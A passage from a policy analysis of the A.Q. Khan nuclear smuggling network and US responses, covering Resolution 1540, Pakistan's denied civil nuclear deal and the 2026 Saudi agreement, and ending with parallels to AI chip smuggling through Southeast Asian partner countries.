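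The claim is poorly supported. Kiriakou produced no document, and he had worked on terrorism rather than Khan's network, so his knowledge was probably second-hand. An earlier second-hand claim of his was wrong. In 2007 he said that the prisoner Abu Zubaydah had talked after one waterboarding session, but government memos released in 2009 showed that the CIA had waterboarded him at least 83 times. Saudi Arabia did have close ties to Pakistan and may have wanted to protect Khan. But a request not to kill him would not explain why Washington failed to press for an interview.

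### Whether Pakistan would have retaliated

Events before and after 2004 give some idea of how Pakistan reacted to pressure. In March 2003 the United States penalised KRL over its missile deals with North Korea. Five weeks later Pakistani police in Karachi arrested Walid bin Attash, a planner of the 2000 attack on the American warship USS Cole. That October, Armitage confronted Musharraf with the evidence against Khan. Pakistan began detaining its own scientists. It was still catching members of al-Qaeda the following summer, so the modest penalty and firm private demand had not ended counterterrorism cooperation.

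After NATO forces killed two dozen Pakistani soldiers in November 2011, Pakistan retaliated by closing the supply roads to Afghanistan for seven months. The United States sent goods through Russia and Central Asia instead, at an extra cost that Defense Secretary Leon Panetta put at about $100 million a month. That northern network did not exist in 2004, although the United States then had only about 20,000 troops in Afghanistan to supply, compared with more than 90,000 in 2011. An American aid cut in 2004 might well have provoked Pakistan to close the roads, which would have hurt the American war effort.

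But Pakistan closed the roads over the deaths of its soldiers, not over a request for information. It also had much to lose by retaliating. American security aid alone came to $1.13 billion in fiscal years 2002 to 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Haqqani noted that Washington was also helping Pakistan get $1.7 billion a year from international lenders. A private demand for Khan's testimony, backed by a delay in the F-16 sale, would probably have done little harm to the fight against al-Qaeda. It might have produced only the supplier records, or nothing. The administration had much better reason to fear the effects of a general aid cut, which would have hurt the army whose help it needed and left Pakistan with less to lose by closing the roads.

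## Whether new rules for all states could replace a penalty for one

Six days after Musharraf announced Khan's pardon, Bush responded to the Khan affair with seven proposals for all countries. None of them mentioned Pakistan's government. According to the White House transcript, he said in the same speech that the bomb design the network had sold was "stolen from the Pakistani government", which portrayed Pakistan as one of Khan's victims. Washington had less need to punish Pakistan, a partner, if better rules could prevent another such network. That reasoning holds only if governments adopted the rules and the rules covered the kind of sale Khan had made.

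### The seven proposals

Bush asked for:

1. a wider Proliferation Security Initiative, the 2003 agreement to intercept weapons shipments, so that its members would also arrest smugglers, close their workshops and freeze their money;
2. a UN Security Council resolution requiring every state to outlaw proliferation, control exports and secure sensitive materials;
3. an expansion of the programmes that secured Cold War weapons and found civilian work for weapons scientists;
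4. a ban on selling enrichment or reprocessing equipment to any country without full-scale plants of its own, with reliable reactor fuel for countries that gave up both technologies;
5. a rule that from 2005 only countries that had signed the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader rights, could import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes;
6. a special committee of the IAEA's board to concentrate on inspections;
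7. a bar on board and committee seats for countries under investigation for breaking nonproliferation rules.

The proposals on enrichment, the Additional Protocol and board seats were aimed mainly at buyers. Bush named Iran and North Korea as countries that had exploited the NPT and complained that Iran had just finished a two-year term on the IAEA's board. The interception of shipments and the Security Council resolution did more to address suppliers.

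### Intercepting shipments

The United States and ten other countries started the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003. Its members share intelligence, track suspect cargo and practise searching ships and aircraft. Bush presented the seizure from the BBC China as a model of what members could do. Orton and Cirincione recorded that the 9/11 Commission wanted the initiative to draw on NATO's intelligence and planning and to bring in Russia and China.

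Membership in the Proliferation Security Initiative grew quickly. Its *Endorsing States List* (2024) has 116 names, including Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Switzerland, all countries where Khan's associates had worked. Pakistan, China, India and South Africa are not on the list, and neither is Russia, although it joined in 2004. The members still meet and train together, and the initiative's *PSI Statements and Press Releases* lists a 2025 exercise in France.

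Joining the Proliferation Security Initiative creates no legal duty. Its twentieth-anniversary statement describes it as "flexible" and "voluntary" (Proliferation Security Initiative, 2023), and its members act only within their own laws and existing international law. The BBC China operation worked because a German company owned the ship and the German and Italian authorities were willing to help. The initiative would have been much less useful against the flights between Pakistan and North Korea, since the direct route crosses China. It also depends on knowing which cargo to stop.

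Bush's plan to target workshops and bank accounts advanced mostly through national measures, such as the executive order the United States used to freeze Khan's assets in 2009.

### Old weapons and new enrichment plants

The weapons-security programmes expanded. In March 2004 American and Russian experts removed highly enriched uranium fuel from a research reactor in Libya, and in 2011 the G8 countries extended their joint funding beyond its original ten years. Russia let its main agreement with the United States on these programmes lapse in 2013. The programmes had little to do with the Khan network, which did not rely on stolen Soviet material or unemployed scientists.

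The proposed ban on enrichment sales would have permanently divided the world between countries with enrichment plants and countries without them. Canada and others that might want to enrich their own uranium objected, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group never adopted it. The G8 instead agreed in June 2004 to start no new sales for a year, and renewed the pause while the suppliers group argued. In 2011 the suppliers group agreed that a buyer of enrichment technology must belong to the NPT, comply with its inspection agreement and have an Additional Protocol in force. Until the buyer has a protocol in force, a regional inspection arrangement is enough, an exception that suited Argentina and Brazil.

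Bush's promise of fuel also took a milder form in 2017, when the IAEA opened a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that countries can draw on without giving up enrichment.

Neither the ban nor the conditions would have stopped Khan, because they restrict only what members of the group may sell, and Pakistan was not a member. Iran and Libya had gone to Khan because they could not buy enrichment plants openly. A stricter ban on open sales, without action against secret ones, might even have raised the price a smuggler could charge.

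### Inspections and the IAEA's board

The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not make the Additional Protocol a general condition of supply either. Brazil, a member of the group, refused to sign one. Adoption has still spread, and the IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force in June 2025, out of 191 with inspection agreements. The United States brought its own protocol into force only in January 2009.

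Bush's proposed condition was also weak because it required only a signature. Iran would have qualified because it had signed in December 2003, but it stopped applying the protocol in 2006. Inspections under the protocol were more valuable than the trade rule because they improve the chance of finding a buyer's undeclared workshops. They would have revealed much less about a supplier such as Pakistan, whose weapons programme was closed to inspectors.

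The IAEA's board created a special committee on inspections in June 2005 and gave it two years to work. Its members could not agree on any recommendations, and it ended in 2007. The IAEA also did not adopt the proposal to bar countries under investigation from serving on its board. It would not have affected Pakistan, because Pakistan had not broken any inspection agreement. A Pakistani official became the board's chairman in 2010.

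### What Resolution 1540 requires

Only the proposal for a Security Council resolution became binding on all states. Bush first asked for the resolution on 23 September 2003, eleven days before searchers opened the BBC China's containers, so it did not begin as a response to the Khan affair. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials needed almost three months to draft it, another three to persuade the other four permanent members, and one more to win over the remaining ten.

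The resolution filled two gaps in existing treaties, which dealt mainly with governments and only thinly with private traders, and which did not cover countries that had chosen not to join. The record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) shows that New Zealand's delegate welcomed the draft partly because it would restrain those countries too.

Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004), every state must:

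- give no support to non-state actors who try to obtain, make or trade nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them;
- pass and enforce laws against such people and anyone who helps or pays for them;
- account for sensitive materials and guard them;
- police its borders and the brokers who arrange deals;
- control exports, transit, trans-shipment (moving goods on through a third country), re-export and the financing of such trade, with penalties for violators.

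Two definitions limit these duties. A non-state actor is anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The term therefore covers a government scientist who sells without permission, but not one whose government has lawfully approved the sale. "Related materials" are items that could be used for these weapons and are covered by a relevant treaty, an agreement among exporting countries or a national control list. Aluminium of an unlisted grade is not covered, even if someone intends to make centrifuges from it. The Council merely "calls upon" states to draw up control lists, and only "when necessary".

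The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to respond to threats to peace with binding orders, sanctions or military action. In this case it used only binding orders. The resolution requires states to punish smugglers but sets no penalty for a state that fails to do so. An American official told the Arms Control Association that it was "the toughest mandate" the UN could give, which was true of its legal force. But punishing a state would require a separate Council decision, which any of the five permanent members could veto. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a legal briefing published in September 2004, concluded that the resolution's effect would depend largely on whether a monitoring committee and supportive governments could get states to carry it out.

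### How the Council won Pakistan's vote

Pakistan raised more objections than any other Council member. On 22 April 2004, six days before the vote, Munir Akram told an open debate that Pakistan had recently "detected and dismantled" a network involving its own nationals and those of other countries. He added that states seeking weapons had often used private traders as their instruments, which shifted attention from the seller to the buyers. He then went through Pakistan's complaints about the draft. The main ones, and what came of them, were these:

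| Pakistan's objection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The Council had no right to write laws for sovereign states, especially when five of its members had both nuclear weapons and vetoes | Each state passes its own laws under its "national procedures" |
| Chapter VII could open the way to sanctions or force | Chapter VII stayed, but Britain and Germany said that any enforcement would need a new Council decision |
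| A new committee might harass countries over why they had not joined the NPT | The sponsors limited the committee to two years and confined the wording on treaties to countries that had joined them |
| The vague term "related materials" might impose the control lists of groups that Pakistan did not belong to | The definition still refers to such groups' agreements, but the resolution obliges nobody to join them |

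At Pakistan's request, the sponsors also put all the binding paragraphs together, so that nobody could mistake the later appeals for orders.

The United States publicly assured Pakistan that the draft would not apply to past actions. James Cunningham, the deputy American ambassador, said in the April debate that it set a standard for future conduct "rather than judging past actions". The Philippine delegate listed non-retroactivity among the points the sponsors had stressed. The preamble included the same assurance through the word "henceforth".

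The sponsors could have passed the resolution without Pakistan, which had no veto, because they needed only nine votes out of fifteen. But they wanted every country to change its laws, and a unanimous vote made that easier to ask. Washington also gave up very little with the concession, because it had already decided not to hold Pakistan's government responsible for the sales. The assurance covered only the resolution, so the United States could still apply its own sanctions laws or withhold F-16s.

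The negotiations also narrowed the resolution when China had the word "interdiction" removed, leaving a vaguer call for "cooperative action" against trafficking. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, described the result as a code of conduct that the five permanent members could accept, whereas the original idea had been closer to a tool for stopping weapons by force.

### What states have done since

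After the vote, Germany's ambassador said he hoped the committee and the resolution would complete their task within two years, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004). The Council has kept renewing the 1540 Committee, which says its current mandate runs until 30 November 2032.

States had until October 2004 to report what they were doing to comply. By March 2026, 185 had sent a first report and eight had not, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by an independent research group. The number of reports is a poor measure of progress because a state can satisfy the request by describing what it intends to do. The committee's experts also keep a table for each country, in which an "X" marks a requirement that the country has taken some step to meet. The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* warns that an "X" does not mean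 the country has fully met the requirement, and that the tables are not a tool for measuring compliance. The committee therefore does not publicly judge whether Pakistan, or any other state, is obeying the resolution.

Export control laws are a better test, and the results are uneven. Six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, had passed one by March 2026, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Malaysia, where SCOPE had made the centrifuge parts, passed its law in 2010. Some of the countries without such laws may have little sensitive industry, but a smuggler can use any port with weak controls. The committee only recently published its first guide to national export controls, and states don't have to follow it.

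In March 2026 only six of the committee's nine expert posts were filled, and it had no chair because Council members were still arguing over who would lead which committee. The United States wanted to give the experts more freedom, while Russia wanted the committee to control them strictly. American diplomats complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. The UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* says that agreement even on the committee's yearly programme "cannot be taken for granted". The committee must finish a full review of how states have carried out the resolution by December 2027.

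### If the resolution had existed in 2003

If the Council had adopted the same text in January 2003, when SCOPE had just begun shipping parts to Dubai, the resolution would have required the most from the United Arab Emirates. The country would have had to control trans-shipment, re-export and finance, the services that Tahir's company in Dubai provided.

Malaysia would have needed a law against brokers like Tahir, and could then have tried him instead of detaining him without trial. It would also have had to control exports of centrifuge parts. But a customs officer would have struggled to apply that rule to SCOPE's crates, because even nuclear experts could not identify the contents with certainty.

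Pakistan would have had to account for KRL's surplus centrifuges and end the exemption that let defence agencies export without a licence. It would also have needed a law it could use to prosecute Khan. He had left the laboratory by then, and he was a non-state actor under the resolution's definition unless someone in authority had lawfully approved the Libyan order.

The pardon would then have been harder to defend as a purely Pakistani matter. A state that must "adopt and enforce" laws against nuclear smuggling cannot easily pardon the biggest nuclear smuggler within a day of his confession. Pakistan could have replied that pardons were part of its national procedures, which the resolution allows states to follow. That might have been legally sufficient, but Boucher could not have said so readily that it was not for the United States to judge.

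Even so, a resolution passed in January 2003 would probably have come too late to stop the deliveries. SCOPE sent its last consignment that August. The actual resolution set no deadline for passing laws, and Cunningham said the United States did not expect states to have finished by their first reports. Pakistan took well over a year after the vote to put its own export controls in place. To disrupt the sales to Libya, the Council would have had to act in the 1990s, and governments would have had to enforce the rules against people they trusted.

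### What the rules could and could not replace

The best argument for general rules is that a penalty on Pakistan would have reached only part of the network. Cutting Pakistan's aid would not have changed the law in Dubai or given Malaysia a reason to inspect a factory. A rule for all states could do both. It also required no finding that Musharraf's government was guilty, so Washington could promote it without risking his help against al-Qaeda. Pakistan accepted such a rule more than four years before the State Department sanctioned Khan. Yourish and D'Souza reported that India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, responded to the affair by hoping for a UN system to prevent secret transfers, although India had more reason than most to want Pakistan punished.

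But the resolution was written to stop private smugglers, and Khan had run a state laboratory. In a hypothetical case, KRL's director sells centrifuges to another government in 2005. If he acts alone, he is a non-state actor, and Pakistan must prosecute him. If the army chief has secretly approved the sale, the director's status depends on whether that approval was "lawful", which Pakistan's own courts and officials would decide first. If the president and the army chief have formally decided on the sale together, the director is not a non-state actor, and the duty to outlaw private trade does not apply to him. Pakistan would still have to maintain export controls, but the same leaders would be issuing the licence. The resolution is therefore weakest when the government is most responsible for the sale, which is not true of the ordinary law of state responsibility.

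The assurance about the past made this weakness matter less to Pakistan in 2004, because nobody could use the resolution against Pakistan over Khan, whichever account was true. It also let Pakistan accept the new duties without admitting anything. On the day of the vote, Akram told the Council that Pakistan had already met most of the requirements, though its parliament had not yet passed the export law.

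General rules also did little to produce information about the network. The resolution calls on each state to report its laws, but not what its citizens have sold. The clause closest to a demand for disclosure requires states to combat trafficking "including through international cooperation when necessary". A government worried about copies of the network's bomb designs could have argued that this obliged Pakistan to help trace them after April 2004. But the clause defers to each state's own legal authorities, so Pakistan could still have refused. Without Khan's information, customs officers also knew less about which companies and brokers to watch.

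Washington could have promoted new rules at the UN and pressed Pakistan over Khan at the same time. If Pakistan had ignored the rules and let the sales resume, the Security Council could have punished it only if all five permanent members, including the United States, agreed. American officials would then have had to choose between penalising Pakistan and protecting a partner they needed, a choice they had avoided in 2004.

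## Whether denying Pakistan a nuclear deal was a penalty

The United States never formally penalised Pakistan's government over Khan's sales, but it did refuse Pakistan the civilian nuclear trade it badly wanted. In 2005 Washington offered this trade to India, which also had nuclear weapons and had also stayed outside the NPT. Pakistan asked for the same and did not get it. Royce and Curtis both thought the Khan affair ruled out such an agreement with Pakistan, which makes the refusal look like a penalty. Whether it was one depends on whether Khan was really the reason, and whether a refusal can work as a penalty if nobody says what it is for.

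### What India received

Before the US-India nuclear deal, American law and the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group barred reactor sales to countries like India and Pakistan unless they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. On 18 July 2005 Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced an exception under which India would open its civilian plants to the IAEA and could then buy reactors, fuel and technology. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, noted that Washington did not demand that India join the NPT or let inspectors monitor its military programme.

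Congress set the terms in 2006, and they are now in the U.S. Code. Before the president could waive the usual rules, he had to determine, among other things, that India:

- had a credible plan to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones;
- had completed the legal steps towards permanent IAEA inspection of the civilian ones;
- was making substantial progress towards an Additional Protocol;
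- was working with the United States towards a treaty to end the production of bomb material;
- was supporting efforts to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing technology;
- was taking steps to secure sensitive technology, including by enforcing export controls.

Pakistan could have met some of these conditions. Its power reactors were already under IAEA inspection, and it had passed an export control law in 2004. The condition on enrichment technology was more awkward, since the Khan network's centrifuges had come from a Pakistani state laboratory. But that condition concerned current policy, and Pakistan could have argued that its policy had changed.

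Congress also let the president disregard actions India took before 18 July 2005 that would otherwise have blocked nuclear exports, mainly its bomb tests. A similar clause for Pakistan might also have had to cover Khan's sales, because the same law bars nuclear exports to a country that the president finds has helped others towards a bomb and has not done enough to end that help. Few members of Congress would have wanted to vote for such a clause in 2006.

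### The refusals

Bush flew to Islamabad straight from New Delhi, where he and Singh had just settled the details of the Indian deal. At a press conference on 4 March 2006, a journalist asked whether he was working on one for Pakistan. Bush said that Musharraf had raised the subject, and that he had explained that India and Pakistan had "different needs and different histories". The White House transcript, *President Bush and President Musharraf of Pakistan Discuss Strengthened Relationship* (2006), does not mention Khan. The Associated Press' *Bush says Pakistan unfaltering in fighting terrorism* (2006) reported that the White House described the answer as a diplomatic way of saying no, at least for now. Arab News' *Pakistan Committed to War on Terror* reported that Foreign Minister Kasuri took the hopeful view that a deal might take some time.

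"Histories" very probably referred to Khan, but the word was vague enough for Bush's hosts to interpret differently. Earlier in the same press conference, Bush had called Pakistan "an important partner in fighting proliferation".

Pakistan asked the Obama administration for a nuclear deal at ministerial talks in Washington in March 2010, and received help with its conventional power stations instead. In October 2015, American newspapers reported that the administration was exploring a deal. Haqqani described the reports to a House subcommittee that December, in testimony published as the Hudson Institute's *Civil Nuclear Cooperation with Pakistan*. The Washington Post reported that the United States might support an exemption for Pakistan in the Nuclear Suppliers Group if Pakistan limited its weapons and missiles to what it needed against India's nuclear threat. The New York Times reported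 that American officials were worried about a small battlefield weapon that would be harder to guard than larger ones. Pakistan's Foreign Office replied that "no deal" was under discussion and that Washington had made no demands.

The reported terms concerned Pakistan's arsenal and did not include an interview with Khan or the release of his purchasing records. If Khan's past was still the main obstacle to a deal in 2015, Washington was not asking Pakistan to do anything about it.

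The dispute extended to membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, when India applied and Pakistan applied a week later. The group admits members only by consensus. China has held that the group should first agree on rules for countries outside the NPT, which it has not done. Both applicants therefore remain outside, but this affects India much less because its 2008 exemption already lets it buy reactors and fuel. Pakistan also has reason to fear that India might join first, since India could then veto Pakistan's application.

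### Whether Khan was the reason

Besides Khan's record, opponents of a deal for Pakistan cited India's greater value as a partner, Pakistan's growing arsenal, and its resistance to a treaty on bomb material. Some of these reasons cannot explain what Bush said in 2006.

The dispute over the treaty came later, after the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also works by consensus, agreed in May 2009 to start negotiations on ending production. Pakistan then blocked them. It objected that the treaty would leave existing stocks alone and so preserve India's lead, and that India could now run its power stations on imported uranium and save its own for bombs. This complaint had some merit. American law made it a policy to seek a halt in production by India, Pakistan and China, but only "encouraged" India not to increase its output in the meantime.

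Pakistan's growing arsenal also became a stronger objection to a deal. Kerr and Nikitin put it at about 60 to 90 warheads in 2011 and cited an estimate that Pakistan was producing at least 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year for weapons, enough for five or six more warheads. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* now gives a figure of at least 170. Kerr and Nikitin could not tell how far Pakistan was expanding its nuclear facilities in response to the American deal with India. If the deal did prompt some of that expansion, it helped create one of the later reasons for refusing Pakistan.

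The Bush administration, by contrast, saw India from the start as a rising power that could balance China, and American companies hoped to sell it reactors. Haqqani told the subcommittee that India had six times Pakistan's population and an economy of $2 trillion, against $245 billion for Pakistan. He did not think any of the symbolic, economic or security reasons for the Indian deal applied to Pakistan. He mentioned Khan's sales only in passing. His main objections were Pakistan's support for militant groups and its wish to be India's equal.

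Israel also stayed outside the NPT and did not get an exemption from the suppliers' rules, although it was a much closer American partner than Pakistan and had no known equivalent of the Khan network. A country with a clean record on exports could therefore still be refused. India was the exception, and its own record was not spotless, since it had made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

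Khan's record was therefore probably enough to prevent a nuclear deal in 2006, two years after his confession. But Pakistan would probably not have received one even if he had never sold anything, and the main effect of his record was to make the refusal easy to defend.

### Reactors from China

Pakistan could still buy reactors from China. By 2022 China had supplied four at Chashma, in Punjab, and two larger ones at Karachi. Together the six can generate more than 3,000 megawatts. Work on another at Chashma began at the end of 2024.

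China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and the group's rules forbid new reactor sales to Pakistan. China said the later reactors at Chashma fell under an agreement it made before joining. The United States disputed this but could not enforce the rules, which are not legally binding.

In a 2014 article that Haqqani quoted, Munir Akram, who had represented Pakistan at the UN in 2004, wrote that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had "no leverage" over Pakistan, which already had "robust" cooperation with China. He doubted that other countries would offer similar cooperation even if Pakistan joined the group, for political and financial reasons. If he was right, Pakistan lost few reactors by being refused a deal, because it could not have afforded many Western ones.

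The Indian deal also brought less business than its supporters had hoped. Sharon Squassoni cites it in the Arms Control Association's *Saudi Arabia's Gilded Nuclear Sweetheart Deal* (2026) as a case in which the expected contracts did not come through. India did gain access to foreign uranium and, more importantly for Pakistan, acceptance as a responsible nuclear power.

### The arguments for and against calling it a penalty

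Someone who thinks Pakistan was penalized can start from that loss of status. Withholding a benefit can be a penalty even if the offender had no right to it, as when a bank refuses a loan to a customer because he once defaulted. The refusal also affected Pakistan's government, whereas the American designations of 2009 applied to people and companies. It has lasted for two decades. If Haqqani was right that Pakistan's leaders wanted a nuclear deal mainly to show that they were India's equals, the refusal denied them what they most wanted from a deal, and Chinese reactors could not make up for that.

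The case against calling the refusal a penalty is stronger. Washington never announced it as a response to Khan's sales or told Pakistan what would end it. Even if Pakistan had handed over every invoice from the network, Washington could still have refused on the grounds that Pakistan was not India, so the refusal gave Pakistan no reason to disclose anything.

Denying Pakistan a nuclear deal was also a poor warning to others. Suppose that in 2010 the army chief of another American partner was deciding whether to let a state laboratory sell centrifuges. He would have seen that Pakistan had received F-16s and billions of dollars in aid after such sales came to light. Pakistan lacked a nuclear trade agreement, but so did every other country outside the NPT except India, so he could not have worked out how much of the denial was due to Khan.

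The refusal is better described as a loss to Pakistan that Khan's sales helped cause than as a penalty, because it did little of what a penalty is meant to do. Pakistan's leaders may well have experienced it as a punishment, though, and many Pakistanis saw it as another American double standard.

### The case for a conditional deal

Several American specialists wanted the United States to offer Pakistan a nuclear deal with conditions instead of refusing one. C. Christine Fair, a scholar of Pakistan's army, proposed a deal in early 2010 that dealt directly with the Khan affair. Pakistan would have had to cooperate against nuclear supplier networks, as Congress had just described in section 203, and show lasting progress against terrorist groups. In return it would have gained acceptance of its nuclear status, which Fair thought might achieve more than money or conventional weapons had. Fitzpatrick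 argued in 2014 that the West should offer Pakistan a path to normal nuclear relations if it adopted accepted nuclear rules.

In 2015 Toby Dalton and Michael Krepon, two arms control analysts, proposed different conditions. They wanted Pakistan to limit its short-range nuclear weapons, stop blocking the treaty on bomb material, separate its civilian and military plants, and sign the nuclear test ban without waiting for India. They argued that Pakistan could not win an arms race with a much richer neighbour and would be safer if it stopped trying. Outsiders would gain limits on the weapons that worried them most.

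Haqqani thought any such offer would backfire. American aid and F-16s in the 1980s had not kept Pakistan from building the bomb, and he saw no reason reactors would now persuade it to limit its arsenal. He expected an offer to convince the army that it could get what it wanted from Washington without changing its behaviour. Akram's article supports part of this objection from the Pakistani side. He wrote that most Pakistanis did not believe "normal" status would make them safer, particularly if India did not have to accept the same limits.

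These objections apply more to the proposals for limiting Pakistan's weapons than to Fair's proposal for a deal in exchange for information about the network. Pakistan regarded its weapons, unlike old records of sales to Libya, as essential to its survival. Handing over the records would have been a smaller concession, and Washington could have withheld the benefits until it had them. By 2010, however, much of the information was out of date, and Pakistan had just reacted furiously to section 203, which contained a weaker request for the same help. The offer would have had a better chance in March 2006, when Musharraf raised the subject himself.

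### Khan's record in the Saudi debate of 2026

Washington has still not announced a nuclear agreement with Pakistan. In September 2026 it signed one with Bangladesh, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh, US sign pact on 'civilian nuclear cooperation'* (2026). A month later American and Pakistani officials agreed to cooperate more closely on energy. The American aims were to help meet Pakistan's energy needs and arrange long-term supply contracts, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan, US agree to enhance cooperation in energy sector* (2026). Cooperation has moved faster in mining, where an American company, US Strategic Metals, signed a memorandum worth about $500 million in September 2025 with an engineering organisation run by Pakistan's army.

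Khan's name now comes up more often in arguments about Saudi Arabia. On 22 July 2026 President Donald Trump's administration announced a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement with the kingdom, and it sent the agreement to Congress in August. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, says the two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia would be commercially viable. The agreement does not require an Additional Protocol. Its own inspection arrangement covers only sites where the two countries cooperate, and the Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) notes that this arrangement would not let inspectors follow up evidence of secret work elsewhere.

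In the Washington Examiner's *If the Saudis want a nuclear arsenal* (2026), Andrea Stricker and Tyler Stapleton warned that if the agreement did not keep Saudi scientists out of an American-built enrichment plant, the scientists could learn enough to build a secret one, as Khan had done after working with Urenco's designs. The comparison is fair, but it covers only how Khan acquired the technology, not how he later sold it.

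*Analysis Pakistan Nuclear History* (2026), from the Indian news site Prabhasakshi, draws a looser connection, noting that North Korea tested its first bomb seven months after Bush and Musharraf's press conference. But that bomb used plutonium from North Korea's own reactor, so Khan's centrifuges did not supply its material.

Pakistan is part of the Saudi debate because it signed a defence pact with Saudi Arabia in 2025. Pakistan's defence minister said at the time that its nuclear programme would be "made available" to Saudi Arabia if necessary, according to Ynetnews' *US experts warn Saudi uranium enrichment possible under proposed US nuclear deal*. Supporters and opponents of the agreement can both cite this. Saudi officials have warned that they could turn to China, Russia or even Pakistan if Washington refuses enrichment, which is an argument for the United States to keep the business.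 Jon Wolfsthal, a former adviser to the Biden administration, opposed enrichment in the kingdom but told Schifrin, Sagalyn and colleagues in *Critics warn U.S. nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia could fuel proliferation* that the question was whether the Saudis would be less likely to build a bomb if they worked with the Americans than with the Chinese or the Pakistanis.

On 1 December two Democratic senators said they expected a vote within days on blocking the Saudi nuclear agreement, but The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) described the attempt as unlikely to succeed in both chambers. The senators voting on it do not have a full account of Khan's dealings with Saudi Arabia, which was on Weiss's list of countries Khan had visited. No public evidence shows that Khan sold anything there.

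## What the case implies when AI chips or model weights leak through a partner country

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his opening statement, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said companies were using intermediaries in third countries to evade American controls, and Chinese developers were reportedly using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand remotely (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The United States is on good terms with all three governments, as it was with Pakistan's in 2004, and must again decide how much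 to demand of a partner when sensitive technology leaks through that partner's territory.

### How chips get round the controls

The United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Rules from 2023 cover any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. This score is roughly the number of trillions of operations the chip can carry out each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, which developers used to train many well-known models, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

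Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security repeated this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the guidance came amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia had been able to buy the chips anyway. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned exporters that a customer's address in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates was not enough to determine whether they needed a licence.

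Until November 2026, a company in Singapore or Malaysia with no Chinese parent could generally buy the chips without a licence. That left several ways to get them, or the use of them, to a Chinese customer:

- the company could resell the servers and ship them on, perhaps with false papers;
- a Chinese firm could finance the company and hide who really owned it;
- the company could keep the chips in its own data centre and rent them out over the internet.

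Reselling chips to China without a licence and hiding a Chinese parent company broke American rules, but renting out computing power generally did not. Khan's network also used false descriptions and middlemen, but it had no equivalent of remote rental, because Libya could not have enriched its uranium with centrifuges that stayed in Dubai.

The controls allow some sales. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed how it reviews licence applications for certain chips (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The government also charges a 25 per cent fee on some Nvidia chips sold to China, according to Reuters' *Senator accuses US Commerce Department of failing to stem flow* (2026). A partner could fairly ask why it should police a trade from which Washington takes a share, much as Pakistan complained of double standards. American officials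 could answer that a licensed sale lets them choose the chip and the customer.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) says that prosecutors under President Trump have charged 17 people in six investigations, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. In one case, a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 over exporting and trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A month later, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to send chips to China through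 Malaysia and Thailand, and alleged that 400 had arrived. Court cases cover only smuggling that investigators detected, so they give a minimum for the total.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-known inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres. It took that name in March 2023, when its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, became a director that month. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. Bloomberg said Megaspeed, a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business, had become South-East Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips.

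American investigators want to know whether any of those chips went to China. No authority has found that Megaspeed broke the rules. The company says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance.

The official timeline begins well before the public scandal:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation after noticing suspicious activity.
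- In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs service began their own inquiry into several companies.
- In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list. American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation, which continues.

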